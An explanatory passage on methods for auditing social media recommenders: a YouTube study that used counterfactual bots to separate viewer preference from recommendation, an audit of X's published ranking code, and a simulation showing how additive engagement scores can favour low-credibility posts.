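A bot that clicks every recommendation may end up watching partisan videos, but a real viewer might have watched them anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this by copying real people. From the browsing records of a US panel, they selected 125 viewing histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right videos. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, which gave YouTube the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The others took the top "up next" suggestion, a random video from the sidebar or a random video from the homepage. The researchers defined

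preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the recommended path.

Preference was positive under all three rules, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Following the recommendations led to more moderate videos than these viewers had chosen themselves. A second experiment switched bots from a far-right history to a moderate one. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after about 30 videos, but the homepage kept recommending a few for at least 90.

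The method separates preference from recommendation less completely than the formula implies, because a person's own choices also depend on what YouTube suggests. Suppose the homepage offers 15 videos, one of them far-right, and a viewer always picks that one. A bot that picks at random will choose it one time in 15, and the difference will count as preference under the formula. Yet the viewer might never have found those videos without the homepage. The experiment is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not, on average, lead such viewers to more extreme videos than they were already choosing, but it did not test what they would have watched without a recommender.

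Friends play little part in this design. On X, a bot would also have to copy the person's follow list, and the researcher could then vary that list separately from the history of likes.

### What published code shows

Published ranking code does not remove the need for test accounts, because it can be incomplete. X published code in 2023, updated it in September 2025 and released a rewritten version in January 2026. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the code that assembles the "For you" feed and traced each decision back to the models and data behind it. At 13 points they could trace no further because they had reached something X had not released.

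Explicit rules are the easiest part of the code to check. In the 2025 code, the default settings multiply a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author, and by another 0.75 if it is a reply, so a reply from an unfollowed author keeps about 56% of its score. Comparing versions also shows how the rules changed. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for viewers who followed them and by two for others. The 2025 code dropped those boosts, though the prediction model still used each author's subscription status as an input.

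But X can override the defaults with settings it doesn't publish. The 30 weights that combine the predicted likes, replies and other reactions are all zero in the 2025 release, and the models that make the predictions are missing. Some of the code is left over from 2023 and no longer runs, which could lead a reader to report a mechanism that X has abandoned. Outsiders also can't confirm that X uses the code it published.

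One component of X's code labels posts as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as being for metrics only, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the released ranking that used it. A ranking can still favour one side without any information about parties. Whether X's does depends on its trained parameters and on users' behaviour, neither of which is in the code.

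### Rebuilding the ranking in a simulation

Researchers can supply the missing parts themselves. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the ranking from X's 2023 code and ran it in a simulation calibrated to posts about the 2024 US election. A simulation, unlike a test account, lets researchers follow a cascade through many users and rerun it under a different ranking rule.

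They focused on the step that adds up the predicted reactions:

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(retweet) + 0.5 × P(like) + other terms.

Because the score is a sum, many expected likes can make up for few expected replies, a property Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. For example, an invented post with probabilities of 0.01 for a reply, 0.05 for a retweet and 0.30 for a like scores 0.335. A second invented post, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.08, scores 0.32 and ranks lower, even though it has twice the expected replies.

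This helps misinformation if such posts draw mainly quick reactions. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for those linking to low-credibility websites and 46.4% for those linking to high-credibility ones. In the simulation, changing the weights barely narrowed the gap in exposure between the two kinds of post, and sometimes widened it. Holding back a post's score until the model predicted enough replies and quotes narrowed the gap considerably. In the weights X published in August 2026, the weight for replies fell from 13.5 to 5.0.

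The simulation shows that an additive score can give low-credibility posts an advantage, but the size of that advantage on X is much less certain. The simulated users' behaviour is calibrated on people whose feeds X had already ranked, so it reflects some of the real algorithm's influence. Li and Gao also treat replies as a sign of thought, but cross-party replies on Twitter tended to be more toxic than others. A rule that requires replies might therefore reward posts that provoke the other side.
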